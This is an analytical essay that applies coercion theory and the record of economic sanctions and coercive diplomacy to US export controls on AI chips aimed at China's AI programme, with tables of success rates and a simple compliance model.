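# What export controls and other pressure can achieve against a rival's AI programme

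## What counts as coercion, and what could be demanded of an AI programme?

Export controls forbid companies to sell or transfer listed goods, software or services abroad without a government licence. Since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to AI chips, the processors that do the large parallel calculations behind chatbots, coding agents and image generators. China also controls exports, including rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. Both governments treat advanced AI as a source of economic and military power, and each has reason to fear what the other might do with a lead.

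A state can also put pressure on a rival's AI programme by imposing sanctions on firms, banning investment, mounting cyber-attacks, threatening military force, or offering trade and technology in exchange for restraint. (The programme here means the companies, state bodies, data centres, chips, models and researchers with which a country builds advanced AI.) The state may want the rival to go more slowly, to stop before some dangerous level of capability, to give up something already built, or to put other people in charge. Scholars of international relations have studied most of these aims since the 1960s under the name of coercion, but they had armies, missiles and nuclear programmes in mind, so their distinctions need some adjustment to fit AI.

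### Why AI needs chips, and how an export control works

To train a modern AI model, engineers run huge amounts of text or other data through a network of numerical values, called weights, and adjust them a little at a time to improve the output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can be done in parallel. An AI chip therefore contains thousands of small arithmetic units with fast memory to supply them with data, and companies link tens of thousands of these chips into clusters. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running models. Because running a finished model also takes compute, companies have to divide their chips between training and serving users.

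A chip shortage first delays training and prevents experiments for which no chips are left over. As a rough calculation, suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then needs about 2.9 million chip-days, which takes a company 96 days with 30,000 chips and 289 days with 10,000. Better training methods can recover some of the lost time.

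The supply of these chips depends on very few firms. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States and its allies can therefore withhold the chips or the machines needed to make them.

An export control works through the seller. The government publishes a list of technical thresholds, such as a chip's calculating speed or how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. A company needs a licence to ship a product above the threshold to a restricted destination. In the United States, it applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Another list names particular buyers. American rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American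 technology or software, so a rule written in Washington can bind a factory in Taiwan. All of these orders go to exporters. The Chinese buyer receives no demand to accept or refuse, which matters a good deal for whether the control coerces anyone.

### Deterrence, compellence and coercive diplomacy

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make another state choose to do, or not do, something it could still refuse. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something from making someone hand it over. A strong enough army can take a town whatever the inhabitants want. To coerce them, it has to hold back some harm that they can still avoid by giving way, and they have to understand what giving way would require. Schelling regarded this power to hurt as bargaining power, which works best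 when nobody has to use it.

Schelling divided coercion into deterrence and compellence, a word he coined. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), an introduction for military officers, defines deterrence as using a threat to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence as using a threat to make an adversary do something. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, because the punishment comes only if the target takes the forbidden action. Compellence usually needs a deadline, and the punishment often begins at once and continues until the target complies.

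The two also differ in assurance, the promise, stated or implied, that compliance will spare the target both the punishment and further demands. Biddle points out that this promise is easy to believe in deterrence, since no attack is under way. A compelled target has to trust that an attack in progress will stop. It also has to submit in public, whereas a deterred state can say that it never meant to act. Outsiders cannot prove otherwise, so it is hard to establish that deterrence worked, even long afterwards.

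Bratton (2005) found in *When Is Coercion Successful?* that scholars disagree about what counts as coercion. Some limit the term to compellence, while others include deterrence. They also disagree about whether coercion has already failed once bombing begins. As a result, they judge the same events differently. One scholar counts the 1991 Gulf War as a failure of coercion because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until the coalition used force. Another counts it as a success because air power helped to get Iraq out of Kuwait without an occupation of Iraq. The broader definition, which includes deterrence, is more convenient for AI because much of what a government fears from a rival's programme has not happened yet.

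The political scientist Alexander George worked on a narrower strategy, coercive diplomacy, which uses threats or limited force to make an opponent stop or reverse an action already begun. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (2nd edition, 1994), George and Simons prefer this term to compellence because compellence covers both defence and blackmail, and because it suggests relying almost entirely on threats, whereas they want to leave room for persuasion and compromise. Any force should be exemplary, meaning just enough to show that more could follow. In April 1961, for example, President Kennedy ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms, which was enough as an exemplary action because the threat of intervention was credible.

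According to George and Simons, a policy maker who adopts the strategy must decide what to demand, whether to create urgency, what punishment to threaten, and whether to add a reward. These choices produce different variants of the strategy. An ultimatum combines a specific demand with a time limit and a threat. In the "try-and-see" approach, the coercer makes a demand without a deadline or an explicit threat and waits for the response. In the "gradual turning of the screw", it announces from the outset that pressure will rise step by step. A series of ever tighter chip rules can resemble this last variant, but it only qualifies if somebody has told the target what would make the tightening stop.

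### George's three types of demand

George and Simons sort coercive diplomacy into three types by what the coercer demands. In Type A, the opponent must stop short of its goal. In Type B, it must undo what it has already done. In Type C, it must make changes in its government, on the theory that the hostile policy will end only when the people behind it go. Their table lists deterrence as a separate strategy because it concerns an action the opponent has not begun.

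George and Simons claim that coercion becomes harder as the demand grows more ambitious. A larger demand takes more from the target and strengthens its will to resist. A coercer that asks for more than its own vital interests require will also care less about the outcome than the target does, and the target may well notice. George and Simons call this difference an asymmetry of motivation, and they advise a coercer to shift it in its own favour by demanding only what is essential and offering something in return.

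Levy's *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (2008), a study of George's work, offers a psychological explanation for part of this ranking. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. They weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size and take greater risks to avoid it. A state should therefore resist a demand to undo what it has done, which means a loss, harder than a demand to stop where it is, which means forgoing a gain.

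In a footnote, Levy notes an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. If a state measures itself against a position higher than its current one, it will see stopping as a loss. In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leaders who measure themselves against that target might see a halt at today's level as a loss, and they would then resist a Type A demand about as much as a Type B one.

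George and Simons conclude that the type of attempt had little causal relation to the outcome in the book's seven American cases. Among the Type A attempts, they count Laos in 1961–62 as a success, Vietnam in 1965 as a failure and Libya in 1986 as ambiguous. Type B pressure succeeded in the Cuban missile crisis but failed against Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990–91. The only Type C case, Nicaragua in the 1980s, was also ambiguous, though they are convinced by their contributor Bruce Jentleson's argument that Type C attempts have little prospect of success.

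Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that what the target stands to lose is a better guide to the outcome than the type of demand, which predicts it poorly. The demand on North Vietnam was nominally only to stop, but it threatened the cause its leaders were fighting for. Khrushchev had to remove missiles already in Cuba, but the demand threatened no vital Soviet interest, and Kennedy offered substantial concessions alongside it.

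George also limited coercive diplomacy to defence, meaning a response to an opponent who has changed the existing situation in his own favour. Levy is sceptical of this limit because the parties will disagree about who is defending, and because an aggressor can use the same technique, as Hitler did in the 1930s with a string of limited demands, threats and promises that each demand was the last. The same disagreement would arise immediately over AI. A company that trains a large model in its own country crosses no border, and no treaty forbids the training, so an American demand that a Chinese company stop might look defensive in Washington and like blackmail in Beijing. This would matter in practice, since George and Simons observe that a coercer who can appeal to a clear violation of international norms finds it easier to gather support abroad and isolate the target.

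### Coercion and technology denial

A chip control can hurt a rival without coercing it, because coercion requires a demand that the target can accept or refuse. Technology denial means withholding goods or knowledge so that a rival can do less, whatever it decides. Schelling's list of what a country can do forcibly includes denying access, alongside seizing, disarming and confining. He was writing about military force, and an export licence is a much gentler instrument, but the success of both depends on the opponent's strength and ingenuity rather than its wishes.

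(The military literature uses "denial" in another sense as well. Deterrence by denial, in Biddle's account, persuades an enemy that an attack would fail. It is still coercion, because the enemy has to be persuaded.)

The same measure can serve as denial or as a threat. Schelling gives the example of jail, whose success is measured by how many criminals are behind bars if the aim is to keep them out of mischief, but by how few people end up there if the aim is to frighten people into obeying the law. Similarly, a chip control intended as denial succeeds when the chips do not arrive, while one intended as a threat succeeds when the target changes course and the exporter gets its licence, or when the government never has to impose the control. An official who cites the volume of blocked shipments as proof that a policy works is treating it as denial, even if speeches present its aim as changing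 China's behaviour.

Schelling also argued that brute force accomplishes only what requires no collaboration from the other side. Withholding chips can leave a rival with fewer of them, but it cannot by itself get inspectors into a data centre, obtain the results of a safety test or make a company delete a model, because each of those requires someone on the other side to act.

Brute force can go much further than a licensing rule. An attacker who sabotages a cluster only to put the chips out of action is using brute force. If the attacker also threatens more sabotage unless training stops, the same damage becomes coercion. The effect of pressure also depends on the level at which decisions are made. Schelling recalls that the bombing of London in 1940 was pure terror for the people under it, while for Churchill's government it caused inefficiency, because people came late to work or were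 afraid to go. A Chinese AI company might change its plans to get back on good terms with American suppliers, while the leadership in Beijing may see the same restriction as an obstacle that calls for more money for domestic chip makers.

Denying trade can also become coercion when it comes with a demand. In July 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan while insisting that Japan leave China. George and Simons treat the embargo as a tacit ultimatum because Japan depended on American oil to run its armed forces, so the cut-off created an unstated deadline. Japan's leaders chose to attack. George and Simons identify the extreme American demand as the critical variable, since it left Japan with no acceptable way out.

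An army uses up its fuel and needs more, but chips keep working after they are bought. A chip embargo therefore mainly limits future growth and leaves most existing chips in use, so it doesn't set as clear a deadline as the oil embargo did. This may make it less dangerous, but it probably also makes it less effective at getting a quick concession.

Levy adds that denial and coercion are less distinct over longer periods, because anything that weakens an opponent's capabilities also changes its incentives the next time the two sides deal with each other. A country that has been through a shortage may be more willing to bargain, or it may decide never to depend on the same supplier again.

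### When would the target comply?

The target of a threat has two things to estimate, according to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*: how likely the coercer is to carry out the threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to hold back if the target gives in. One inequality can hold both estimates. It simplifies the bargaining literature and does not come from any single work. The target complies if

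**V < (p_d − p_c) × K + R**

V is the value to the target of what it would give up, K is the damage from the punishment, and R is any reward for compliance. The probability of punishment is p_d if the target defies the demand and p_c if it complies. A target that defies keeps V but expects to lose p_d × K, while one that complies collects R but still expects to lose p_c × K. Compliance is the better choice when R − p_c × K exceeds V − p_d × K, which rearranges to the inequality above.

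The hypothetical target in the table values its programme at 60 and would lose 100 if punished. It has a 0.7 chance of being punished if it defies the demand, and receives a reward worth 10 if it complies. Defiance is therefore worth 60 − (0.7 × 100) = −10 in every row, and only the chance of punishment after compliance changes.

| p_c | (p_d − p_c) × K + R | Result of defying | Result of complying | Choice |
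|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | −10 | −20 | Defy |
| 0.1 | 70 | −10 | 0 | Comply |
| 0.7 | 10 | −10 | −60 | Defy |

The threat is equally severe and credible in all three rows. At p_c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 50, which is less than 60, so the target holds out. At p_c = 0.1, it is 70, so the target gives in. The target's choice changes at p_c = 0.2.

In the last row the target faces the same chance of punishment whatever it does, as with a control that applies regardless of behaviour. The difference p_d − p_c is zero, so K drops out of the sum, and a punishment of 1,000 would give no more reason to comply than a punishment of 100. Only the reward remains, and a reward of 10 is not enough to make the target give up something worth 60. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, makes the same point about threats in general, that pain loses its coercive power when the target cannot avoid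 it. Such a control gives the rival no reason to stop anything, but it may still be a good policy because it may deprive the rival of a great deal.

Chip controls are prone to this problem because the state that imposes them benefits directly from the harm they do. Schelling wrote that coercion can work when the target's pain gives the coercer little satisfaction compared with what the target could do for it. Most sanctions fit that description, since they cost the sender trade and bring it nothing directly. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would also hurt the threatener, provided the target believes it, so these costs need not undermine the threat. They also give the sender a reason to stop once the target has complied. A chip control costs American exporters sales, but a government that fears Chinese AI gains from every month of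 delay, and would keep gaining after China had accepted some limit. Chinese officials who reason this way will put p_c high, whatever an American negotiator promises.

The numbers are useful for reasoning but not for forecasting. George and Simons doubt that anyone can fully measure the variables in such a model, and they stress that V depends on the demand. V also includes the humiliation of yielding in public, which Biddle, citing Alexander Downes, says coercers tend to underestimate. V also varies within a state. Bratton points out that governments are coalitions of people who have often staked their careers on the disputed policy. A finance ministry, an army and the founder of an AI company could each value the same cluster differently.

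### Demands on an AI programme

The table applies George's typology to AI, with one possible demand for each aim. It also adds slowing, which falls outside the typology because it involves no demand on the target. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Aim | Example demand | What compliance would look like | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Do not begin a training run above a stated size | The run never starts | Barely, and the reason would stay unknown |
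| Type A: stop short of the goal | Stop at an agreed level of capability or compute | Work goes on below the line and larger runs stay on paper | Only with access to chips, records or models |
| Type B: undo the action | Dismantle clusters, or withdraw a frontier model | Chips leave the buildings; the service ends and the owner deletes every copy of the weights | Clusters in part; deleted weights hardly at all |
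| Type C: change the government | Replace a government or, by extension, a company's management | New people hold the posts | Yes for the posts, much less for what the new people do |
| Slowing (outside the typology) | None | None, since the rival agrees to nothing | Chip deliveries and release dates in part; the cause of a delay with difficulty |

Deterrence and Type A are hard to tell apart here. Bratton gives the example of telling an army not to go further, which asks it both to stop what it is doing and to refrain from something new. AI developers work in a series of training runs, so stopping at a threshold largely means not starting the next big run. The distinction depends on whether the rival is already pursuing the goal. If a company has bought the chips and announced the model, a demand to stop is Type A, because the company would have to give up a project in which money and reputations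 are already invested. A warning about a kind of system that nobody is yet trying to build is closer to deterrence, and the rival can comply without admitting it.

The choice between a capability threshold and a compute threshold affects whether the target can comply at all. A developer can plan in advance how many chips to use and for how many days. But better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models over time. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and a company might cross the threshold by accident. George and Simons list a clear objective among the conditions that favour success, and by that criterion a compute threshold is the better demand, even though the coercer is worried about capability.

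Biddle describes successful compellence as visible to everyone, because the target has to act. That is true of an army leaving a province, but a company that stops at a compute level does nothing visible. Its data centre draws power and gives off heat as before, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The coercer would need inspectors, devices that report what the chips are doing, or a source inside the company. Without one of these, it may reward a state that has cheated, or go on punishing one that has complied, which raises p_c and weakens its own threat.

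A Type B demand could apply to a large cluster or to model weights. An outsider could see that a cluster had shut down, though perhaps not where its chips went. Weights are harder to check because they are a file, so a company can shut down a public service in an afternoon and keep a copy on a few disks. If it has published the weights, as several Chinese developers do with their models, other people hold copies that no government can recall, however willing it is. Publication is therefore even harder to undo than a completed seizure of territory, which George and Simons call extremely difficult to reverse.

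Type C does not fit AI programmes well. George and Simons were writing about governments, and regime change is about the largest demand one state can make of another. Much of an AI programme sits inside companies, though, so a coercer could demand the removal of a chief executive or a board and leave the state's rulers in place. Beijing might find that easier to accept than dismantling its largest clusters, in which case a Type C demand would be easier to meet than a Type B one, reversing the usual order. Outsiders would soon see who the new managers were, but they could not be sure that those managers had changed the plans the coercer objected to.

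Slowing a rival's programme doesn't require the rival's agreement, and therefore requires no assurance. It fits with another strategy that George and Simons list as an alternative to coercive diplomacy, the "test of capabilities", in which the defender meets a challenge by outperforming the opponent. Their example is the airlift that kept West Berlin supplied in 1948. A government that wants to stay ahead in AI can withhold chips and build faster at home without demanding anything of its rival. Analysts can judge progress by estimating how many chips the rival has received and how far its best models trail the frontier. Finding the cause of a gap is harder, because a model may be late because of a chip shortage, a failed design or a company's decision to use its compute to serve customers.

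## How often has coercion worked, aim by aim?

George and Simons studied only seven cases. Other scholars have since compiled dozens of cases of military threats and hundreds of economic sanctions. The success rates they report for political demands range from under 5% to about 40%, and much of the difference comes from how each author defines success.

### Threats and limited force since 1990

In *Coercive Diplomacy*, Jakobsen (2007) counted 37 attempts by Western states between 1990 and 2005 to stop or reverse military aggression, weapons programmes or terrorism. He calls them exchanges because one dispute can include several; the war in Bosnia included seven. He counts explicit threats, sanctions and limited force, but not implicit threats or shows of force.

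Jakobsen counts an exchange as a success if the adversary complies at least partly out of fear. A success is "cheap" if the coercer used no force and "costly" if it used limited force. Full-scale war counts as a failure of coercion even when the coercer wins. Whether force was limited or full-scale depends on whether the adversary chose to comply while it could still have fought on, not on the number of bombs. If the adversary later went back on its word, the success was temporary.

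| Aim | Exchanges | Lasting success | Temporary success | Failure | Unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or undo aggression | 21 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Stop a weapons programme | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop terrorism or support for it | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| All, counting Libya once | 37 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 4 |

(Libya's two rounds appear under both weapons and terrorism, which is why the rows add up to 39.)

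Five of 37 attempts at coercion, or 14%, achieved lasting success. Western states needed limited force for three of them, in Bosnia in 1995, Iraqi Kurdistan in 1996 and Kosovo in 1999, while Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2003 gave way without it. Counting temporary successes as well raises the rate to 41%. If the 37 attempts are grouped into the 16 disputes they belonged to, five disputes, or 31%, ended in lasting success. Which rate matters depends on what the coercer needs. A government that only wants a rival to pause for a year might be content with a temporary success.

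Jakobsen argues that coercion will fail against a highly committed opponent unless it contains four things, which he calls the ideal policy:

1. a credible threat to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objectives, quickly and at little cost
2. a deadline
3. credible assurances against future demands
4. an offer of rewards for complying

Western states met all four conditions in seven exchanges, and all seven ended in at least temporary success. They got at least temporary compliance in eight of the other 30. That is a large difference, but Jakobsen goes too far in writing that coercive diplomacy is guaranteed to fail without the ideal policy. By his own coding, Libya is a lasting success that did not meet that standard, and the 1996 cruise missile attack on Iraq came with no deadline, reward or assurance.

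The first condition also limits what the seven successes can prove. A coercer that could defeat its opponent quickly and with little loss starts from a very strong position, and such opponents may yield more easily to any reasonable policy. None of the nine exchanges over weapons programmes met the condition, because no Western state could find a way to destroy what it objected to both quickly and with little loss.

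Even a strong coercer can struggle with the rest of the list, because it has to frighten the opponent and reassure it at the same time, and because offering rewards to an aggressor brings accusations of appeasement at home. Jakobsen blames most of the failures on the coercers. In the 1990s, they often lacked the will to threaten force credibly. After September 2001, few targets doubted American resolve, but Washington's demands for regime change gave them little reason to comply.

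### One book, two success rates

*The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, is the best-known study of American attempts at coercion after the Cold War. Its chapters cover Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, Haiti, North Korea, the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96, Iraq from 1990 to 1998, and terrorism. Art said at a United States Institute of Peace briefing in June 2003 that coercive diplomacy had met its objective 20% of the time. But Norton (2004), in a review of the book, reports that Art concluded it failed two times out of three. That agrees with the success rate of about 32% that other writers quote from the book.

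The two figures most likely rest on different counts. The briefing refers to "no fewer than eight cases", but one success in eight is 12.5% and two are 25%, so Art was either rounding or counting separate attempts within the cases. With so few attempts, a small change in the coding changes the success rate a lot. In a set of 15, for example, three successes make 20% and five make 33%.

Several of the cases could be classified differently. Haiti's military ruler gave in only after he had confirmation that an invasion force was on its way, so Haiti might be a last-minute success or a very short war. Norton thinks the first phase in Somalia looks more like deterrence, and that one of the missile attacks on Iraq may have been simple reprisal. The book treats Kosovo as a failure because NATO went to war, while Jakobsen counts the bombing campaign as a costly success. Robert Gallucci, who took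 part in the 1994 negotiations with North Korea, said at the briefing that the book was wrong to call them a failure. Jakobsen codes them as a temporary success.

The range of 20% to 32% is therefore about as precise as this evidence allows. Art also warned against trying coercive diplomacy without being ready to go to war if it fails. Norton replies that a state that has already decided on war loses little by trying threats first, and that some of the recorded failures may be such attempts, from which nobody expected much.

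### Economic sanctions, goal by goal

Sanctions have a much longer record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Splitting some long cases where the goals changed gives 204 episodes. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* later extended the count to 224 episodes up to 2014.

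Hufbauer and his co-authors score each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, an episode needs at least a 3 on both scales. A 3 for the result means "somewhat successful", so a partial success can count. Hufbauer calls these standards tolerant and defends them by arguing that total victory is rare in diplomacy.

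His table lists successes and failures in two periods. Added together, they give the following rates.

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Episodes | Success rate | Rate since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23 | 46 | 50% | 46% |
| Regime change and democratization | 29 | 90 | 32% | 30% |
| Military impairment | 10 | 32 | 31% | 30% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 36 | 28% | 40% |
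| Disruption of military adventures | 4 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| All | 76 | 224 | 34% | 33% |

A modest change might be the release of a political prisoner. Military impairment means weakening the target's armed strength, and a military adventure is an attack short of a major war. For the three most ambitious goals other than regime change, coercion has succeeded in 15 of 53 episodes since 1970, or 28%, although Hufbauer's text gives 22%.

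Modest demands clearly succeed more often than the rest, which fits George's view that coercion gets harder as the demand grows. But this pattern doesn't hold among the larger demands. Regime change, supposedly the hardest demand, succeeded in 32% of episodes, compared with 24 of 88 (27%) for the other three major goals combined.

### Why does regime change not come last?

Regime change may succeed more often than other major goals because senders demand it mainly from weak states. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, lists the successes claimed in the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer study. The eleven governments in the destabilization category include those of Laos, the Dominican Republic, Uganda and Lesotho, and none ruled a great power. However, the targets for other goals were usually weak too. Hufbauer finds that the sender's economy was much larger in the great majority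 of cases, and that it makes little difference whether it was ten times the size or 200 times. Economic size therefore does not explain the difference in success, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 32% to a large country.

Generous coding is another possible explanation. Democratization can come in stages, and a rule that accepts partial success could credit a sender when the target held an election but kept the same people in power. The rates also depend heavily on how cases are grouped. In the 1990 edition, destabilization succeeded in 11 of 21 cases, or 52%, and modest policy changes in only 33%. By 2014, the destabilization category had grown to 90 episodes and included democratization, and the two rates had roughly swapped, so the ranking is weak evidence of which aims are easier to achieve.

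Military force may also have produced results credited to sanctions. *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, a set of slides by Kimberly Elliott, one of the study's authors, separates episodes with sanctions alone from those that also involved military force. Its figures cover the 204 episodes to 2000. "Conflict management" in her table appears to be the category that Hufbauer calls "military adventures".

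| Goal | Success with sanctions only | Success with sanctions and military force |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 56% | 50% |
| Regime change | 29% | 60% |
| Conflict management | 29% | 100% |
| Military impairment | 13% | 63% |
| Other major | 38% | 67% |

The percentages for regime change are consistent with about 16 successes in 55 episodes without force and 6 in 10 with it. (The 100% figure appears to rest on a single episode.) Force therefore helps a great deal, but senders use it too rarely for it to explain the overall result. Sanctions alone still achieve regime change as often as they achieve conflict management, and much more often than they achieve military impairment.

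Pape attributes nine of the eleven destabilization successes to force: five coups with foreign sponsors, Tanzania's invasion of Uganda, guerrilla wars in Nicaragua and Rhodesia, and the threat of an American invasion of the Dominican Republic. He calls one of the other two a trade dispute and the last undecidable. Elliott's column may count only open military force by the sender, in which case it would exclude many of these episodes. The economic losses also suggest that sanctions were not the main cause. The median loss among the eleven countries was 1.9% of national income, and South Vietnam lost only 0.3% before its president was killed in a coup in 1963.

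Violence by others probably explains more of the 32% success rate than any other factor, so the rate is poor evidence that economic pressure by itself removes governments.

The military impairment row is the most relevant to chip controls, because they also aim to weaken a rival's capabilities. Sanctions alone achieved this in 13% of episodes, which is consistent with two successes in 15. When sanctions were combined with force, the rate was 63%, or five in eight, but the best-known examples are the blockades of the two world wars.

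### Pape's recount

Pape re-examined all 40 successes that the 1990 edition claimed among its 115 cases, including those with aims other than regime change, and accepted five. He attributed 18 of the others to force, found no real concession by the target in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and judged the evidence unclear in three. That leaves a success rate of just over 4%, or 6% (five in 85) if one excludes the cases he thinks never belonged in the data.

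Three of the five remaining cases concerned small matters. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv in 1979, and El Salvador kept three murderers in prison in 1987. In the other two, South Korea decided in the 1970s not to buy a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed the border in 1989.

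Pape counts sanctions as a success only if the target concedes a significant part of the demand after the threat or start of sanctions, and if no other explanation is more credible. When a concession came long after the sanctions but soon after a military threat, he credits the threat unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time. This rule favours military explanations over economic ones. In the Suez crisis of 1956, for instance, he attributes the British and French retreat to a Soviet nuclear threat and gives American economic pressure no credit.

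Pape also excludes strategic embargoes, his term for denying an adversary technology to limit its military capability. Most of the American chip controls fit this description, so neither his 4% success rate nor Hufbauer's 34% shows whether the controls slow China down.

The two studies also disagree about whether sanctions work better when they cost the target more. Hufbauer reports that sanctions that achieved a major goal cost the target nearly ten times as much as those that failed. Pape finds no significant relation after recoding the cases, mainly because he credits several of the costliest successes, such as Iran in 1951 and Rhodesia, to force instead of sanctions. He adds that Iraq did not give in even though sanctions cost it 48% of its national income for over five years.

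According to a summary accompanying Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), Elliott replied that Pape had mistaken the study's purpose. She and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, while he asked whether they caused it. A government that is also prepared to use force can learn something from Elliott's rate. But a government that hopes to avoid war by imposing sanctions needs to know what they achieve alone, and for that purpose Pape's scepticism is justified.

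Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, objects to sorting results into successes and failures, because a policy can carry a state part of the way to its goal. He also asks what a success rate of 35% should be compared with. That would be an excellent batting average in baseball, but nobody has comparable averages for diplomacy, propaganda or war. Comparing it with Jakobsen's 14% for coercive diplomacy would mislead, because Jakobsen requires lasting compliance from committed opponents, while Hufbauer accepts partial success and includes requests to free a prisoner.

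Baldwin also sees little value in the advice to keep demands modest. He writes that it doesn't help someone who wants to cross a river to be told to stay on this side. By the same reasoning, the 50% success rate for modest demands is of little use to a government that fears a dangerous AI system, unless a modest demand would reduce the danger.

### When the threat alone is enough

All these figures may understate what economic pressure can do, because when a threat works, the sender doesn't need to impose the sanction and the episode may go unrecorded. Drezner (2003) makes this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* with a simple model in which the sender threatens to cut off trade unless the target meets a demand. If the target refuses, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanction. Sanctions hurt both sides, so both would prefer to settle before sanctions are imposed.

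The sanctions that senders impose come disproportionately from disputes that were hard to settle. If both sides knew each other's resolve and could divide the issue in any proportion, they would always settle. The sender would threaten only when the threat was sure to work, and would never have to impose a sanction. In practice, the target may underestimate the sender's resolve, the issue may be impossible to divide, or the two sides may not trust each other to keep a bargain.

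Testing this requires a record of threats, but governments often keep threats secret in security disputes, because the target doesn't want to be seen giving in and the sender may want to hide that it backed down. Drezner instead studied American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where the law sets out a formal procedure for making threats. In these data, a case counts as a success only if the target changed its behaviour, rather than just passing a law or making a promise.

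| Subject of dispute | Success after a threat only | Success after sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The success rate is 42% when counting only the imposed sanctions and 59% across all 195 disputes. The difference for trade alone just misses conventional statistical significance, but the other two differences are clear.

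The correction for security disputes could be much smaller. Drezner argues that the same bargaining logic applies to them, but a government may accept new fishing rules far more readily than limits on a weapon. Some unrecorded threats also failed, with the sender quietly giving up instead of imposing sanctions. Senders may also avoid making threats they expect to fail, which would raise the recorded success rate.

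Still, the few threat-only cases in the older data support the same conclusion. Drezner found five in the 1990 edition, which coded four of them as complete successes. Two of the five, South Korea and El Salvador, are also among the five successes that Pape accepted.

Later researchers built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) database partly to fill this gap. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid and sanctions threats, cites a 2013 analysis of TIES by Bapat and colleagues, which found threats of severe costs far more effective than other threats. This fits Drezner's model, but only a sender that has not yet used its strongest measures can take advantage of it. The record of imposed sanctions is the better guide to the chip controls that the United States has already imposed.

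Newer overall estimates are close to the old ones. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) cites a success rate of about 30% from Felbermayr and colleagues, who compiled the Global Sanctions Database. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (Center for a New American Security, 2019) puts the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20% for most targeted ones, including those aimed at a single economic sector. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) concludes from cases between 1935 and 2022 that economic damage is far easier to achieve than political success, and that targets adapt when pressure rises gradually.

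### What the record implies for a large, nuclear-armed rival

China has several characteristics associated with failed sanctions. In the Hufbauer data to 2000, sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where relations had been cordial beforehand, 33% where they had been neutral and 18% where they had been antagonistic. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave way in 47% of episodes and autocracies in 27%. When the United States acted alone, it succeeded in only 11 of 54 episodes since 1970, or 20%. These groups overlap, so the rates can't be multiplied together, but they suggest a starting estimate below 20% for a demand on China, rather than the overall rate of 34%.

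Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that allies make better targets than rivals because both sides consider future disputes as well as the cost of the present one. An ally that gives in loses little beyond the issue at hand, since it does not expect the sender to exploit the concession later, whereas a rival fears that giving in will weaken its position in the next dispute. The paradox is that governments are most eager to use sanctions against the countries least likely to yield.

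The United States cannot credibly threaten to defeat China quickly and with few losses, the first item on Jakobsen's list, because China has nuclear weapons. American strength does not guarantee success against weaker states either. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, notes that powerful states, especially the United States, have a surprisingly poor record in coercive diplomacy. Drezner warns in slides from MIT Seminar XXI's *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* that great powers are the states most able and willing to resist sanctions, and that they can retaliate with their own. His two examples of the risk are the embargo on Japan in 1941 and CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from about 1950.

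Hardly any of the recorded cases resemble a demand on China's AI programme. Pakistan is the only target in Jakobsen's data that had already tested nuclear weapons when the pressure began. It complied for a time in 2001 with a demand about its support for the Taliban, then resisted. Jakobsen excluded the crises between the United States and China over Taiwan because the threats were implicit. Art and Cronin's book covers those crises in a single chapter.

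Three of the 40 successes claimed in the 1990 edition of the sanctions study involved targets with nuclear weapons: Britain in 1956, the United States in 1973 and the European Community, which included Britain and France, in 1977. The sender was an ally of the target in 1956 and 1977. The 1973 case was the Arab oil embargo, which Pape found produced no concessions.

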